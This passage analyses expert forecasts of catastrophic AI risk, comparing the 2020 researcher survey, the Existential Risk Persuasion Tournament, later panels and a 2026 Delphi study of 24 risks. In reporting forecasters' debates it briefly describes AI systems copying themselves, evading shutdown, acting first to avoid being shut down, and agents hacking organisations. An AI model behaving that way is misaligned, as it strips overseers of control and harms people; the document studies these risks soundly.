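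Clarke concluded that the team should have asked more open questions and seriously considered interviews, or something like the Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers over several rounds. The team also hadn't registered its analysis in advance, which Clarke considered a reason to be a bit more sceptical of conclusions that go beyond the raw estimates.

The results also depend on who responded. Most respondents had careers in reducing risks from AI, and 44% of the people contacted didn't reply. Astral Codex Ten reports that policy respondents worried slightly more about war and misuse, while technical respondents worried more about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. The differences were around 10% versus 15%, so a different mix of professions would probably have changed the averages only modestly.

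One reader of the survey calculated from it that work on cooperation between countries would be only about half as important as work on the hardest alignment problems, before considering how tractable or neglected each was. The researchers advised against this kind of inference because the respondents were so uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and better cooperation could reduce the risk of misaligned AI as well as war. The reader answered that uncertainty is a reason to spread effort, and that the overlap between the misaligned-AI scenarios and the other two looked small. The reader has a point about uncertainty. But replacing the survey's similar averages with a ranking that puts some scenarios far above others would still require better evidence, and there wasn't much in 2020.

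### What has changed since

The respondents answered more than two years before ChatGPT came out and more than three years before companies began to publish safety frameworks. 69% said they had already lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues thought this might mean only that respondents now expected some other catastrophe to come first.

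The survey put biological attacks, cyberattacks and dictatorship into one category, whereas companies now test models separately for help with pathogens and for hacking. Since the survey, AI agents have hacked real organisations without anyone telling them to. Researchers answering today would have much more evidence about misuse and loss of control. They would also have more developed accounts of slower dangers that they might once have put under "other", so it's hard to guess which categories' shares would grow.

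No later survey appears to have repeated the question in the same form. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) lists two surveys of safety and governance experts, and only the one by Clarke and colleagues asked which scenario was most likely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mainly to find points of consensus and the reasons behind their assessments of the risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers many more hazards, but its experts rated each one separately instead of dividing 100% among them.

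In the *Ragnarök Question Series* on the prediction site Metaculus, 468 forecasters gave a 25% chance that a global catastrophe of any kind, if one happened, would come from an AI failure. Smaller groups gave biotechnology 23% and nuclear war 22%. The top estimates are also fairly close together here, but the series doesn't break down the AI share any further.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the closest recent equivalent, but it uses a far lower threshold. It asked AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions) about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by the end of 2050. Forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by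 military systems, with transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation lower. Infrastructure errors and transport accidents lie outside the three domains unless an AI system is evading control, so at this threshold much of the concern is about ordinary failures. But the report ranks causes by how often forecasters expected them. It doesn't give each cause a share of the probability, and the ranking can't show what would cause an existential catastrophe.

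In *Solving the Right Problem*, a project under way in 2026, the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute say the field still lacks a consolidated overview of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. They hope to work towards a consensus among researchers, starting with a review of published threat models. A shared set of scenarios could reduce some of the overlaps that troubled Clarke and colleagues, but someone would still have to ask researchers how likely each scenario is.

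## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its forecasts by domain

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The 2020 survey had asked researchers to assume a catastrophe and divide the probability among its causes. The institute instead asked how likely catastrophes from AI, pathogens and nuclear weapons were, and separately how likely a catastrophe from any cause was. Readers can compare the sum of the named causes with the total to see how much risk the forecasters assigned to everything else. The forecasts predate ChatGPT, so they are best read as a record of opinion in 2022.

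### How the tournament worked

Of the 80 experts, 32 worked on AI. The others mostly specialised in biological, nuclear or climate risk, or in long-run threats generally. The superforecasters had earned the label by accurately answering short-range questions, such as those about foreign elections and the price of gold, over a year or two.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described four stages to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*:

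1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters and experts joined teams of experts, and they revised their forecasts.
3. The institute merged the teams, so that the two groups had to argue with each other.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise again.

Participants explained their reasoning at every stage and wrote more than five million words. The institute gave prizes for good explanations because it wanted people to persuade others and improve their forecasts.

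The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for questions beyond 2030 it used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards participants for correctly predicting what the other experts and superforecasters will say. Those forecasts are a reasonable stand-in for the truth if the others are trying hard to be right, but if they share a mistake, the method rewards participants for predicting it.

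The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity, roughly 800 million people, within five years. It defined extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. Both definitions depend only on how many people die or survive. If AI systems took permanent control and left most people alive, Ord would consider that an existential catastrophe, but it would meet neither of the institute's definitions.

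The institute kept questions about pathogens out of the tournament's debates and asked them in surveys before and after it, where forecasters gave no written reasons. Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the institute feared months of debate about how a pathogen might kill billions would produce dangerous ideas. Only seven biorisk experts completed the later survey, and the expert figures for pathogens below come from them.

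### The forecasts for 2100

These are median forecasts of the chance of each outcome by 2100. The expert columns show specialists' forecasts for their own fields and all experts' forecasts for "all causes".

| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
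| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Sum of these four | 7.93% | 23.85% | 0.47% | 4.56% |
| All causes, asked separately | 9.05% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

Superforecasters' forecasts for the four causes add up to 12% less than their forecast of total risk for catastrophe, and 53% less for extinction. Asteroids and other natural events explain little of the gap, since superforecasters put them at only 0.05% for catastrophe and 0.004% for extinction. Taken at face value, these forecasts mean superforecasters thought that about half of all extinction risk came from causes not in the table. Experts' forecasts for the four causes add up to 24% less than their total for extinction, but more than their total for catastrophe.

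A residual can't be negative, so the subtraction is flawed, partly because the expert rows come from different people. Nuclear specialists supplied the 8% for nuclear war, while the 20% for all causes also reflects AI and climate specialists, who may have worried less about nuclear weapons.

Overlap between domains also inflates the sum. Participants who thought AI could cause extinction mentioned bioweapons and nuclear weapons among the means, so the same event could count under two headings. Without this double counting, the residual would be larger than the table implies.

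Medians can have the opposite effect. As in the 2020 survey, the medians for individual causes can add up to much less than the total when people favour different causes, leaving an apparent residual that none of them believes in. Rounding could also matter, since a forecaster who thinks the risk is about half a percent may well write 1%.

So the superforecasters' 53% is only a hint that they took unnamed causes seriously, much as Ord did with the catch-all rows in his table. To measure the residual, the institute would have needed to ask each person for it directly.

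The table is also a poor match for the three domains because it covers risk to humanity from any source. It has no row for cyberattacks. The AI row includes every way AI might kill people, of which loss of control is only one. The pathogen rows cover all biological risk, including a virus that a state laboratory engineers without help from AI. Adding the 3% for engineered pathogens to the 12% for AI would therefore count a lot of harm unrelated to AI as AI risk. The institute examined the risk that AI adds in a separate study in 2025.

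### How the ranking changes

Superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. The experts ranked AI as the most likely cause of both outcomes, followed by nuclear war for killing a tenth of humanity and engineered pathogens for extinction.

Dividing the extinction forecast by the catastrophe forecast gives the chance that a catastrophe, if it happens, kills nearly everyone. This ratio shows roughly why the order changes.

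| Cause | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 18% | 25% |
| Nuclear war | 2% | 7% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 33% |

(These are ratios of medians, so they're only a rough guide to what any individual believed.)

Both groups thought an AI catastrophe might end in human extinction, while they saw nuclear war as terrible but survivable. They disagreed sharply about engineered pathogens. The biorisk specialists thought a catastrophe had a one-in-three chance of ending in extinction, while the superforecasters put the chance at about one in eighty.

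The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity, and the median biorisk expert gave 10.25%. The superforecasters' median falls by a factor of five when the threshold rises from 1% to 10% of humanity, and by a further factor of 80 when it rises from 10% to extinction.

The ranking also depends on which experts are counted. According to Williams, biological risk ranks last among the three human-made threats when the forecasts of all 80 experts are pooled, instead of using specialists' forecasts for their own fields. Engineered pathogens rank second in the extinction column based on forecasts from seven people.

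According to a post Hadshar wrote with the institute, the institute also asked participants to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, then the time of 100 new researchers, and then $50 billion in a world that had spent nothing so far. Both groups gave AI the largest share every time, except that the superforecasters put nuclear risk first in their final answer on the $50 billion. They may have thought that AI deserved less in total than nuclear risk but was underfunded at the time.

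### Why experts and superforecasters disagreed

AI experts gave extinction from AI about eight times the probability that superforecasters did. The ratio was about seven for nuclear experts' forecasts of extinction from nuclear war, and 100 for engineered pathogens. History offers little guidance on these risks. Experts and superforecasters gave almost identical forecasts for extinction from asteroids and other natural events, which have a long record. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that this agreement counts against the idea that experts are simply gloomier about everything.

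Recruitment probably explains some of the difference between the experts and the superforecasters. The institute looked for experts partly through organisations that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which such risks are a major concern, compared with 9% of superforecasters. In a reply to a reader, the institute said its biorisk experts were probably more worried than people at an ordinary health security conference would be. About half the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

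Still, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* also found that experts gave higher forecasts than superforecasters. The 110 nuclear experts gave a median 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045, while the 41 superforecasters gave 1%.

Participants argued about whether advanced AI systems would arrive in time, whether people would hand them control of critical systems, and how AI could kill everyone. Sceptics argued that killing everyone would be logistically difficult because millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI system would gain little by hunting them down. Worried participants answered that an AI system might need to succeed only once, and that it might have reason to act first if it expected people to shut it down.

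Experts and superforecasters disagreed less about when advanced AI would arrive than about its effects. Experts expected advanced AI, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and superforecasters expected it by 2060. Experts gave a 25% chance that annual world economic growth would exceed 15% at some point before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Superforecasters seem to have expected society to adopt powerful AI slowly and regulate it.

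Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views over months of discussion. They think this would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if people look for confirmation of what they already believe when they don't risk the embarrassment of being proved wrong. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

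Reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predicted others' answers, seem to favour the superforecasters. The fifth of experts with the best scores gave a 3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, far below the 12% for AI experts as a whole, but that fifth was only five people. Hadshar adds that superforecasters scored higher only because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members talk to each other a lot. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts.

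The experts' biological forecasts are not very consistent with each other either. They expected more bioweapon attacks with over 1,000 deaths by 2050 than superforecasters did (3.4 against 2), but their median forecast for attacks with over 100,000 deaths was zero, while superforecasters expected about 0.19. Yet the experts gave nearly four times the superforecasters' probability of a catastrophe. Williams suggests that participants may not have connected their answers, or that the experts had other routes to catastrophe in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen itself.

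A more basic worry is that these small forecasts may depend on how the question is asked. In the institute's public survey about human extinction, the median answer fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples of small probabilities. Experts and superforecasters are presumably harder to sway than the public, but nobody ran the same test on them during the tournament. A difference between 0.38% and 3% looks small compared with the change in the public's answers.

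### What the adversarial collaboration found

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group of 22 people, this time covering only AI risk. Some participants were very worried about AI and others were sceptical, and the institute had them work through their disagreement. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises the project, and Karger discussed its findings with Rodriguez and Harris. The concerned group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%.

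The researchers considered four explanations for the difference. Participants might not have engaged properly with each other's arguments. They might have disagreed about what would happen in the next few years, or about what would happen over the long run. Or they might have had different worldviews, with disagreements that go well beyond AI, such as how well societies respond to danger.

Karger rejects poor engagement as the explanation for the participants' continued disagreement. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the problem and largely understood each other by the end, but their views converged very little.

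Short-term expectations explained the disagreement no better. The researchers looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and asked participants how each answer would change their estimates. On average, the best question would close only about one point of the 25-point gap. One question was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. A yes would have raised the sceptics' estimate by 0.9 points, from 0.1% to 1%. But they gave a yes only about a 1% chance, so it contributed less than a hundredth of a point to the expected change in their estimate.

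Karger thinks significant evidence supports both of the remaining explanations for the disagreement, long-run expectations and general worldview. Both groups expected powerful AI to arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI systems would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. The groups were also close on the chance of a broader set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, which the concerned group put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. These outcomes included the loss of half the world's population together with a large drop in wellbeing.

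Forecasts for the year 3000 deserve little trust. But the answers suggest that many sceptics thought the danger was real and distant rather than negligible.

A great-power war by 2030 would also have changed the concerned group's forecasts a lot. Karger guesses that they expected a war to speed up investment in AI and so make several AI-related dangers worse. If so, part of what they called AI risk depended on war, and a table with separate rows for the two would not show the connection.

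### How the short-range forecasts fared

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute reviewed them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* and found that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
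|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts did better than superforecasters on the AI questions, though still not well. This doesn't establish that they were also right about the danger. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50. The experts may have expected all technology to move fast, and AI happened to be the field where it did.

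The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The institute also found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views of long-term risk, so accuracy so far is little help in deciding whose forecasts for 2100 to believe.

In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrived by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters' estimate rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. So even if the superforecasters had accepted the experts' view of AI progress, their estimate would still have been lower than the experts' original 2%. The superforecasters' mistakes about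 benchmarks are a reason to raise their estimates, but most of the gap would remain.

The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts put it at 9%.

### The institute's panels of 2025 and 2026

The institute now tracks opinion through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In the first results, published in *Introducing LEAP*, experts expected major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about the speed. The institute later had to revise that write-up because it had not clearly distinguished forecasts of AI progress from forecasts of what the panel would say about it.

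In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about a catastrophe of the same size as in the tournament, but directly caused by AI. It asked for one forecast if AI progress to 2030 is slow, with AI as a capable assistant, and another if progress is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best people at mental and physical tasks.

| Median chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
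|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 2026 forecasts for slow progress are close to those of the 2022 superforecasters, and the forecasts for rapid progress are close to those of the 2022 experts. This resemblance may be partly luck, since the panels consist of different people. It might suggest that the two groups disagreed in 2022 because they expected AI to progress at different speeds, but the adversarial collaboration is evidence against this. More strikingly, AI progressed faster over those four years than almost anyone predicted, yet the experts' long-run figure did not rise above the 2022 level, even in the rapid case. Because both groups underestimated AI progress after 2022 by so much, the slow scenario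 probably deserves less weight than the rapid one.

The institute also asked about a catastrophe from any cause. It divided each person's AI forecast by that person's total and took the median of these shares, which can't be calculated from the tournament's published medians. The median expert attributed 67% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI with rapid progress, and about 30% with slow progress.

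Even in the rapid case, about a third of the risk lies outside AI. The panel did not divide AI's share among biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and other causes. Forecasters also disagreed about what belongs in that share. Some who gave AI a high share argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. On that view, any nuclear war or pandemic in which AI plays a part counts towards AI's share, so the share can grow without the total risk increasing.

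## The Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Unlike the 2026 forecasting panel, the study breaks AI risk down by hazard. The experts' estimates are spread much more evenly than Ord's. When the experts allow for reasonable safety efforts, the top three of the 24 risks make up at most about a quarter of the sum of their estimates, compared with 88% for the top three rows in Ord's table.

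### How the Delphi method works

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times without meeting. Each expert gives ratings and reasons independently, then sees the whole group's anonymous ratings and reasons and can revise. The anonymity gives experts less cause to defer to a famous colleague. The written reasons can also show that two experts disagree only because they read a definition differently. That problem led Clarke to wish for something like a Delphi study after the 2020 survey.

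The researchers ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. From the second round on, experts saw charts of the group's ratings, the accompanying comments and an AI-generated summary of those comments. The survey form also filled in each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to keep an answer without reconsidering it.

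The experts came from 37 countries. To qualify, a person needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI risk. Of those who named an employer, about 45% worked at universities and 4% at frontier AI companies. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed expertise in, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

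### Where the 24 categories came from

The study's 24 risks are the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database that groups 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks into seven domains.

| Domain | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | Unfair discrimination, toxic content |
| Privacy and security | 2 | Loss of privacy, attacks on AI systems |
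| Misinformation | 2 | False information, loss of a shared reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | Weapons and cyberattacks, disinformation, fraud |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | Overreliance, loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | Power centralisation, inequality, competitive dynamics |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | Misalignment, dangerous capabilities, multi-agent risks |

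Biological weapons and cyberattacks share one category, "weapons and cyberattacks", which also includes nuclear weapons, explosives and autonomous weapons. Loss of control corresponds most closely to misalignment, the repository's category for AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values.

The "dangerous capabilities" category includes biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* limits the weapons category to harm that requires a person to use AI as a weapon. Dangerous capabilities covers harm from abilities such as hacking, weapons design, deception and self-copying, whether caused by misuse, misalignment or accident. It also includes persuasion and political strategy, which are outside the three domains.

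### What counted as catastrophic

The researchers used a five-level severity scale and defined each level for ten kinds of harm. Three of the ten show how the scale works.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
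| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among the five levels according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", in which governments and organisations add no new safeguards against AI risks, and again for "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. When a risk could cause several kinds of harm, MIT FutureTech, which ran the study, told experts to use the highest level any of those harms reached. A risk could therefore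 count as catastrophic because of a total loss of privacy, even if nobody died.

The scale has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. The researchers first set the catastrophic level at $10 billion, but six people who tested the survey thought this was too low. Some AI-related risks, such as cybercrime, already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The researchers raised the catastrophic level to $100 billion but left the level below it unchanged, so a $50 billion loss fits neither level.

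### The ratings

Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed at 5% or more.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
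| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| Governance failure | 14% | 5% to 10% |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% |
| Inequality and unemployment | over 11% | 11% |

(The trade site PPC Land supplies the 17% for environmental harm and the 7% for false information. The business-as-usual figure for misalignment comes from adding the reported 8-point fall back to the 9%.)

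These figures are averages across experts, with wide 95% confidence intervals of 17% to 26% for dangerous capabilities and 9% to 18% for false information. The intervals show how much the averages might change with a different sample of experts, but not how far the experts as a group might be from the truth.

The study's top five risks by average severity are dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) instead reported that five risks stood out with higher probabilities. Environmental harm and misalignment both rank above false information when the risks are ordered by the chance of a catastrophe.

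Average severity also makes the risks look more alike than they are. The researchers calculate it by multiplying each severity level's number by its probability and adding the results, as MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains. The top five risks all score between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. The scale counts the step from level 4 to level 5, which can mean an extra $90 billion of damage, the same as the step from level 1 to level 2, which can mean an extra few thousand dollars.

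For example, a risk that is certain to cause severe harm scores 4, while one with an even chance of minor or catastrophic harm scores 3.5 (half of 2 plus half of 5). The first would cost at most $10 billion, but the second has an expected cost of at least $50 billion. The lower-scoring risk is at least five times as costly, so the catastrophe probabilities are a better guide than the severity scores.

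### The three domains' share of the sum

A rough upper limit needs only a few of these numbers. With pragmatic mitigations, the three highest risks each stand at 12% and the other 21 at 5% or more. The share of the top three is therefore at most

(3 × 12) ÷ (3 × 12 + 21 × 5) = 36 ÷ 141 ≈ 26%.

That is about a quarter, whichever three risks on the list are chosen. If all 24 were equal, any three would have a 12.5% share.

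One of the three risks at 12%, environmental harm, falls outside the three domains. Replacing it with misalignment gives the three categories closest to the domains: weapons and cyberattacks (12%), dangerous capabilities (12%) and misalignment (9%). These add up to 33 points, the five other risks with published figures add up to 48, and the remaining 16 add up to at least 80. The three domains' share is therefore at most 33 ÷ 161, or about 20%.

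Under business as usual, the same three categories total 59.5 points. Five others with known figures add 78.4. Ten more are each at 10% or above, and the last six were presumably each at 5% or above, since they were still at that level after mitigation. The total for all 24 risks is therefore at least 268 points, and the three categories make up at most 22% of it.

A different choice of categories changes the result, though not by enough to make the three domains dominant.

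| What counts as the three domains, with pragmatic mitigations | Largest possible share |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks, misalignment | 13% |
| The same, with dangerous capabilities | 20% |
| The same, with biological weapons and cyberattacks as separate risks at 12% each | 26% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks, misalignment, dangerous capabilities, attacks on AI systems, loss of human agency, multi-agent risks | 36% |

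The last row is very generous. It sets each of the three extra categories at 10%, the most they could have without adding to the five risks above 10%, and sets every risk outside the domains that has no published figure at the minimum of 5%.

Risks other than biological, cyber and loss-of-control account for around four-fifths of the summed probability in the study. Taken at face value, this contradicts the claim that those three make up most of the catastrophic risk from AI. But summed probability can be a poor measure of how the harm is divided among the risks.

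### Overlapping categories and the missing joint probability

MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports the researchers' warning that the probabilities aren't independent and shouldn't be combined into one overall figure. The experts did not estimate the chance that at least one of the 24 risks would cause a catastrophe.

The published figures are consistent with a wide range of values for the chance of at least one of the 24 catastrophes under business as usual. That chance would be as low as 21.5%, the figure for the highest single risk, if the same event lay behind all of them, and at least 94% if the risks were independent.

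The sum of the probabilities can validly be read as the expected number of categories that reach the catastrophic level, whether or not the categories are independent. Under business as usual, the experts' averages imply at least 2.7 such categories by 2030. That figure could reflect an average of 2.7 separate disasters, or a smaller chance of one disaster that belongs to many categories at once.

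Overlap among the 24 risks can hide concentration in the three domains. Suppose a company racing its rivals releases a model without proper checks, regulators fail to intervene, and an attacker uses the model to make a virus that kills two million people. This event fits four of the risks: weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and governance failure. If it has an 8% chance, it could add 8 percentage points to each. The last two risks lie outside the three domains, so adding up the points would give a concentration share of 50%, although a biological weapon caused every death.

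Some of the categories are more like causes of other risks than risks themselves. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, calls competitive dynamics an "instrumental risk that creates other risks" (quoted in Burnham, *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*). Bengio and colleagues would call it a risk factor.

The researchers chose the repository's categories partly because its makers had designed them not to overlap. But they acknowledge that the categories overlap in practice, and that a model helping to make a bioweapon could plausibly belong in two of them.

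Removing the clearest risk factors (competitive dynamics, governance failure and lack of transparency) raises the share of the three closest categories with pragmatic mitigations only from at most 20% to at most 23%. The share would exceed half only if much of what experts feared from inequality, environmental harm, discrimination, power centralisation and the other categories also consisted of biological attacks, cyberattacks or AI systems out of control. Some of it may, but the comments suggest that experts often had quite different harms in mind.

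### How a low bar can make risk look flat

The catastrophic level, level 5, has no upper limit. It includes a disaster that kills 1.1 million people, one that kills everyone, and a $100 billion loss in which nobody dies. Experts could give two risks the same 12% chance of reaching this level while expecting one to cause a bad recession and the other to cause human extinction.

Putting $100 billion and a million deaths at the same level implies a price of $100,000 per death. Anyone who values a life at more than that has reason to give more weight to the risks that kill people. The researchers warn that the levels may not match across kinds of harm, and suggest permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

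The money threshold may be especially important for slow, widespread harms. One expert on discrimination wrote that even with pragmatic mitigations, it would be extremely hard to keep the cost of biased AI below $20 billion a year. At that rate, losses would reach the catastrophic level of $100 billion in five years, if an expert counts the whole period together. Such losses would not qualify under California's rule, which requires the damage to come from a single incident.

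Another expert asked whether the survey meant all the harm AI does or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. The example was a formula for estimating kidney function that works less well for some patients, who may then miss out on a transplant. The formula does harm, but the alternative might be an expensive test that the same patients couldn't get. OpenAI addresses this question for its own list with its "net new" criterion. Experts in the study may have answered it in different ways.

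Risk can therefore look evenly spread at the study's threshold and still be highly concentrated in a few risks among the worst outcomes. Suppose three risks each have a 12% chance of killing more than a million people, and the other 21 each have a 5% chance. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in the death toll makes the event about three times less likely for the first three risks and ten times less likely for the others. These rates of decline are invented, because the experts didn't estimate them.

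| More than this many deaths | Each of the three risks | Each of the 21 others | Share of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12% | 5% | 26% |
| 10 million | 3.8% | 0.5% | 52% |
| 100 million | 1.2% | 0.05% | 77% |
| 1 billion | 0.38% | 0.005% | 92% |

A survey limited to questions about a million deaths would produce a figure of 26%, equal to the upper limit in the real study. But if the death toll can't exceed eight billion, the three risks account for 86% of the expected deaths above the threshold, because their rare extreme outcomes would kill so many people.

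If the 21 other risks had the heavier tails instead, the three would account for only 2% of the expected deaths, but the survey's figure would still be 26%. So the study can't establish the three risks' share of expected harm, even if all its probabilities are right.

The first version may be closer to the truth, because a virus that spreads by itself, or an AI system that people can't shut down, has no obvious stopping point, while it is hard to describe how toxic content or biased hiring software would kill a billion people. But this argument doesn't apply to every risk outside the three domains. A permanent worldwide dictatorship could be among the worst outcomes, and the experts gave power centralisation the third-highest chance of a catastrophe.

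### Whether the experts' numbers are too high

A 21% chance that a single category of AI risk will kill more than a million people or cause comparable harm within five years is a very high estimate. The researchers acknowledge that their experts specialise in AI risk and have no track record as forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues. They also note that experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do, as happened in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It is difficult to compare the two studies directly because the tournament's threshold for deaths was 800 times as high.

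The researchers consider their figures broadly consistent with those from forecasting platforms, "within an order of magnitude". That is a wide margin, since 2% and 20% are an order of magnitude apart.

Exaggeration changes the concentration share only if some risks are exaggerated more than others. If every figure were three times too high, the share would be the same. But there are two reasons to suspect that the smaller risks are more inflated than the larger ones.

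The tendency towards equal shares that may have affected the 2020 survey could also inflate small probabilities here. An expert who thinks a risk has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe may still give it 2 or 5 points, because 0.1 seems too precise and zero seems reckless. The Forecasting Research Institute's public survey showed that question format can strongly affect estimates of such small probabilities. A few high answers can also raise the average. If nine experts give a risk no chance of causing a catastrophe and one gives it 50%, the mean is 5%.

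In an extreme version of this correction, the 16 risks without published figures under pragmatic mitigations would each have a 0.1% chance, and the figures for the other eight would be right. The share of the three closest categories would then rise from 20% to 40%. It would stay below half because power centralisation, environmental harm, inequality, competitive dynamics and false information still add up to 48 points.

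Those five figures could be inflated too. Each comes from people who work on that subject, and they may have chosen it because it worried them. The same may be true of the specialists in weapons and misalignment, so it's unclear how correcting for this would shift the comparison. The researchers found that severity ratings differed most in the probability they gave to catastrophic outcomes. Disagreement was greater for risks without a historical record, including misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation.

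One question avoided the problem of separate specialist panels by asking all 272 experts to pick, from the full list, up to three risks that concerned them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and then dangerous capabilities and loss of a shared reality (21.6% each). If every expert had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received about 12.5%. Weapons and cyberattacks received about twice that, which makes it a leading concern, but nearly three-quarters of the experts did not pick it.

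The question about concerns had no severity scale, so experts may have been thinking of harms that would cause fewer than a million deaths. Overreliance on AI, for example, ranked eighth among their concerns but twentieth by severity. Still, the answers suggest that the flat pattern isn't entirely due to specialists rating their own subjects.

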